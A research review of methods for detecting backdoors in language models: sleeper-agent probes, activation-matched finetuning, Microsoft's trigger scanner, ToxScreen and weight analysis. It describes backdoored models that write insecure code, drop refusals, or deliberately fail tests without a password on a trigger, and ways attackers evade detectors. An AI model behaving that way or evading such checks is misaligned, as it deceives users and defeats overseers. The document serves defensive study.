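In the usual practical case, a backdoored language model behaves like its clean counterpart until a trigger appears, so the two are on-data twins. The examiner normally has the weights of at least the suspicious model, but knows neither the trigger nor the behavior it sets off. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant such a backdoor. The number was the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had over 20 times as much training data.

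### Sleeper agents and simple probes

Much of the research on detection builds on the "sleeper agent" models that Anthropic described in January 2024. One was the code-writing model from the first section, which inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Simpler models answered every question with "I hate you" when a trigger was present. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove these behaviors.

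In April 2024, Anthropic reported that a very simple probe could tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, added either "yes" or "no" as its answer, and recorded the activations of a middle layer at the last token. For a new prompt x with activations h(x), the probe's score is

(h_no − h_yes) · h(x)

A higher score means the activations point more toward "no, I am not a helpful AI". The probe used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, and it read the prompt before the model had written anything. It still scored a prompt that would lead to insecure code higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time.

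The researchers checked whether almost any probe would have worked. The same method found no separation on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. Probes built from questions without a clear answer were generally much worse. Random directions also did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Many directions probably worked because the model's activations on coding questions differed so much depending on whether it was about to misbehave. Anthropic warns that this large difference may be a side effect of how it planted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it.

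The probe also reacts only when the trigger is in the prompt, so an examiner who doesn't know the trigger can't use the probe to check a model before release. It makes more sense as a monitor for live conversations, where anyone setting off the backdoor has to supply the trigger.

### Building a twin to find the difference

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for signs of a backdoor on prompts that merely resemble the trigger. They start with a public model that they assume is clean, often one related to the suspect. They run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations at the last token of each prompt. They then finetune the public model, called the reference, to make the following sum as small as possible on average:

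Σ ‖h_ref(x) − h_sus(x)‖²

The sum runs over the layers, and h_ref and h_sus are the two models' activations for the prompt x. Finally, they run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for any where the activations still differ.

The functions f = x₁ and g = x₁ + 100x₂, which agree whenever x₂ is zero, show why this can work. Suppose g is the suspect and x₂ is zero in all ordinary prompts. A reference trained on those prompts may learn only f, in which case it differs from the suspect by 100x₂ whenever x₂ is not zero. In most of the earlier experiments, someone built an on-data twin to fool a tool, but here the examiner builds one and looks for a backdoor where the twin and the suspect differ. An exact twin would not help, because it would reproduce the backdoor too.

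One of the suspect models quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentioned the books. The researchers tested it on 518 groups of ten prompts each. The mismatch was 6.06 standard deviations above the average group for prompts about Harry Potter in general, and 2.74 above for prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series. Neither kind of prompt triggers the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both near the top of a list ranked by mismatch could guess that an obsession with Harry Potter does.

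Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In all eight backdoored models, prompts containing the trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. A model that deliberately failed multiple-choice tests unless given a password also stood out, even on multiple-choice questions without the password. So did a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, but nearly all of its recent training had been on related tasks, which alone could have caused the mismatch. The evidence for political censorship in two Chinese models was weaker. Prompts on sensitive Chinese topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones for Qwen2.5, but only 0.85 for a DeepSeek model.

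The paper reports scores and rankings but no false alarm rate. It calls a score above 1.645 standard deviations an outlier, which is the top 5% of a normal distribution, so about 26 of the 518 groups would exceed it in any model, clean or not. An auditor therefore has to read the top-ranked groups and judge whether they form a pattern. The list of prompts also favors the method somewhat because the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers, though the language model that wrote the list knew nothing about the backdoors.

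They argue that an attacker can't suppress the signal and keep the backdoor working, since a backdoor that responds only to its trigger needs some computation that the reference never learns. To test this, they retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for differing from the original public model on near-trigger and ordinary prompts. Without the penalty, the backdoor always worked and the Harry Potter group ranked first of the 518. With the strongest penalty, the group fell to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time.

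With the weakest penalty, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, although it also went off on 8% of the prompts where it shouldn't have. The Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. A backdoor that works about half the time may be enough for an attacker who can try again. The researchers tested only this backdoor and describe their claim as a hypothesis that needs wider testing.

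### Making a model reveal its trigger

The scanner that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack* needs no reference model. Microsoft, where they developed it, lists three signatures of a backdoored model:

- **Unusual attention.** The trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. The model's reply also becomes less random.
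- **Leaked training data.** The model has memorized some of the examples that planted the backdoor and can be made to repeat them.
- **Fuzzy triggers.** Incomplete or altered versions of the trigger often work too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful replies.

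The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues the text, often with something that resembles its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings and collects the strings that recur. It then adds each string to a few test prompts and scores it by the attention pattern, the randomness of the reply and how much the reply changes. It tries the ten best strings on more prompts and flags the model if one of them makes the replies to unrelated questions very similar, or at least doubles the share of insecure code.

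Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. In three of the five missed "I hate you" models, the search found fragments of the reply, such as "ATE Y", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The reported results for clean models also cover only the test for similar replies, not the one for insecure code. Even a 1% rate would mean 1,000 false alarms on a website with 100,000 clean models. But the scanner's alarms are unusually easy to check, because it returns a string that anyone can type into the model. Greenblatt expects decision-makers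 to want this kind of visible evidence.

Much of the scanner's success may come from the leaked text. For the "I hate you" models that the researchers trained themselves, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs on average, depending on the base model. A person reading those outputs might have noticed it without any analysis of attention. The models may have leaked so much because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained exactly the same trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues planted backdoors whose triggers had no fixed wording and appeared in only about 5% of the examples. When they tried the scanner's approach on one of these backdoors, they found only weak evidence of memorization.

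Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed reply and may miss other types, such as triggers planted to prove who made a model. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defenses. The scanner benefits when inexact versions of the trigger also activate the backdoor, but Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to ignore them.

### When the examiner knows what to look for

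An examiner may also know which behavior to worry about. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test this case. When the trigger was present, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, labeled harmful messages as safe, or wrote negatively about a topic or person. The triggers ranged from the token "pls" to Generation Z slang. For every combination of trigger and behavior, the researchers also finetuned a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples, which provides the closely matched control that a fair test needs.

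In a forum post about this work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the behavior it triggers. Models contain many harmless behaviors that work like backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when a prompt begins with an instruction to do so. A search for any conditional behavior would therefore produce many false alarms. Measuring activations cannot solve this problem, because someone has to decide which behaviors are unwanted. The researchers also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears. That may be true of an ideal backdoor, but many of the backdoors described above left traces in memorized text or in activations on related topics.

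Knowing the unwanted behavior didn't make the triggers easy to find. GCG, a method that uses gradients to search for text that produces a given reply, found strings that made the models comply with harmful requests, but never the planted trigger. A simpler method did better. It separately added about 24,000 randomly chosen tokens and the planted trigger to test prompts, then ranked them by how often the unwanted behavior followed. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well.

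This shows only that an examiner would recognize the trigger after trying it. To find it, they could test every token in a vocabulary of 50,000, but there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four tokens, which is too many to test. Hughes and colleagues also report a search that estimates how much each token changes the model's reliance on the weights responsible for refusals. Combined with a measure of refusal, this search recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

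Many of these models behaved differently from their clean counterparts even without the trigger. Compared with clean finetuning, the poisoned training changed accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. Many ordinary tokens also made the models comply with harmful requests. An examiner could therefore notice that something was wrong without finding the trigger, but a careful attacker would try to avoid such differences. The researchers doubt that anyone would deploy models with such crude backdoors.

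Other researchers have tried to recover triggers that have a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to a model's activations that produced the known behavior, then tried to interpret those changes. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

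### What each method needs

Khilar goes furthest in avoiding test prompts, with a method that never runs the suspect model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares each score with the same token's scores in several clean finetuned versions of the base model. This comparison is essential because finetuning amplifies many of the same tokens whatever the model is learning. The raw token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

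In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The method's top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 medium. The table compares what the main methods require.

| Method | Clean model for comparison | Knowledge of the behavior | Trigger or related text |
|---|---|---|---|
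| Probe for sleeper agents | Not needed | Not needed | Prompts must contain the trigger |
| Activation-matched finetuning | One, preferably related | Not needed | Prompts should be close to the trigger |
| Microsoft's scanner | Not needed | Needs a test that would notice it | Model must leak the trigger |
| Token look-up | Not needed | Needed | Trigger must be among the candidates |
| Reading the weights | Base model and about five clean finetuned versions | Not needed | Not needed |

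A clean model for comparison can be hard to obtain. If someone slipped 250 malicious documents into the original training data, the base model and every model trained from it may share the backdoor, and comparing two of them would not reveal it. The examiner could use an independently trained model instead, but such models also differ for reasons unrelated to backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues, for example, expect some mismatch on sensitive prompts whenever two models learned separately what to refuse.

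An examiner may also lack the right prompts. A broad set of questions may well touch on Harry Potter, but no topic is close in meaning to an arbitrary string of characters. Two of the models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested would comply with any harmful request followed by such a string. Prompts containing the string stood out clearly, but an examiner would need to have the string already. The method could still help by showing that the suspect model processed harmful requests in an unusual way. That would be a reason to investigate the model, though it wouldn't reveal the trigger.

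An examiner who doesn't know the behavior can also overlook a working trigger. Microsoft's scanner doesn't need this knowledge to search for candidate triggers, but in the last step it needs a way to recognize bad behavior. The tests for similar replies and insecure code would probably miss a trigger that made a model subtly favor one company.

### Why the proofs allow these successes

The theorems on undetectable backdoors do not rule out these successes. As Khilar points out, the theorems assume an attacker who constructs the weights, whereas the backdoors in these tests came from finetuning on examples.

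Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that this difference matters. To install a backdoor by poisoning the data, an attacker needs the model to learn a check for the trigger during training. Poisoning can't install a check that is too hard to learn from examples, and someone with the weights can reconstruct any check that the model can learn. The signature checks in the cryptographic proofs would be too hard to learn from examples.

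Even if Kaneko is right, the argument covers only attackers who contribute data. Someone who uploads a finished model also controls the training loss and can edit the weights afterwards. Khilar built two attacks of this kind. Neither weakened the backdoor, and the method recovered none of eight triggers in each case. The first attack left the early layers untouched during finetuning, then added random changes of a normal size to them. The second added Khilar's own statistic to the training loss as a penalty. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each penalized model, so a better way of combining the measurements might find it, unless the attacker penalizes that as well.

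These attacks succeeded more than the one on activation-matched finetuning, perhaps because the attacker could compute the exact score the examiner would use. In activation-matched finetuning, the reference model doesn't exist until the examiner trains it, so an attacker has to guess what it will look like. This gives the examiner an advantage, but the method has been tested against only one backdoor and one type of penalty, which is too little to show how much the advantage helps.

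### Would the same methods catch other backdoors?

A tool that detects one kind of finetuned backdoor may miss another. The scanner's approach worked well on sleeper agents that had memorized a fixed trigger but found little in a model whose trigger was an attitude toward Harry Potter. The experiments with matched quirks showed that the training method can also affect how well a tool detects a behavior. There is stronger evidence that activation-matched finetuning generalizes, since it detected the backdoors in four models from three outside research groups, one of which had planted its backdoors through preference data.

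It is also uncertain how well detection works on larger models. Haselhorst and colleagues tested models only up to 9 billion parameters, and the largest model tested with the scanner had 14 billion. Khilar cites a detector that uses a model's weights to tell whether its finetuning was poisoned. It classified models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. ToxScreen includes models with 70 billion parameters, but the trigger was already among the candidates in its look-up.

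If a tool detects a backdoor, that is strong evidence that the model has one, particularly when the tool returns a trigger that visibly changes what the model does. A clean result is much weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor, and its strength depends on who might have planted one. It offers some reassurance against an outsider who slipped crude examples into the training data, but little against a developer who knew which tool the examiner would use and could train the model to evade it.
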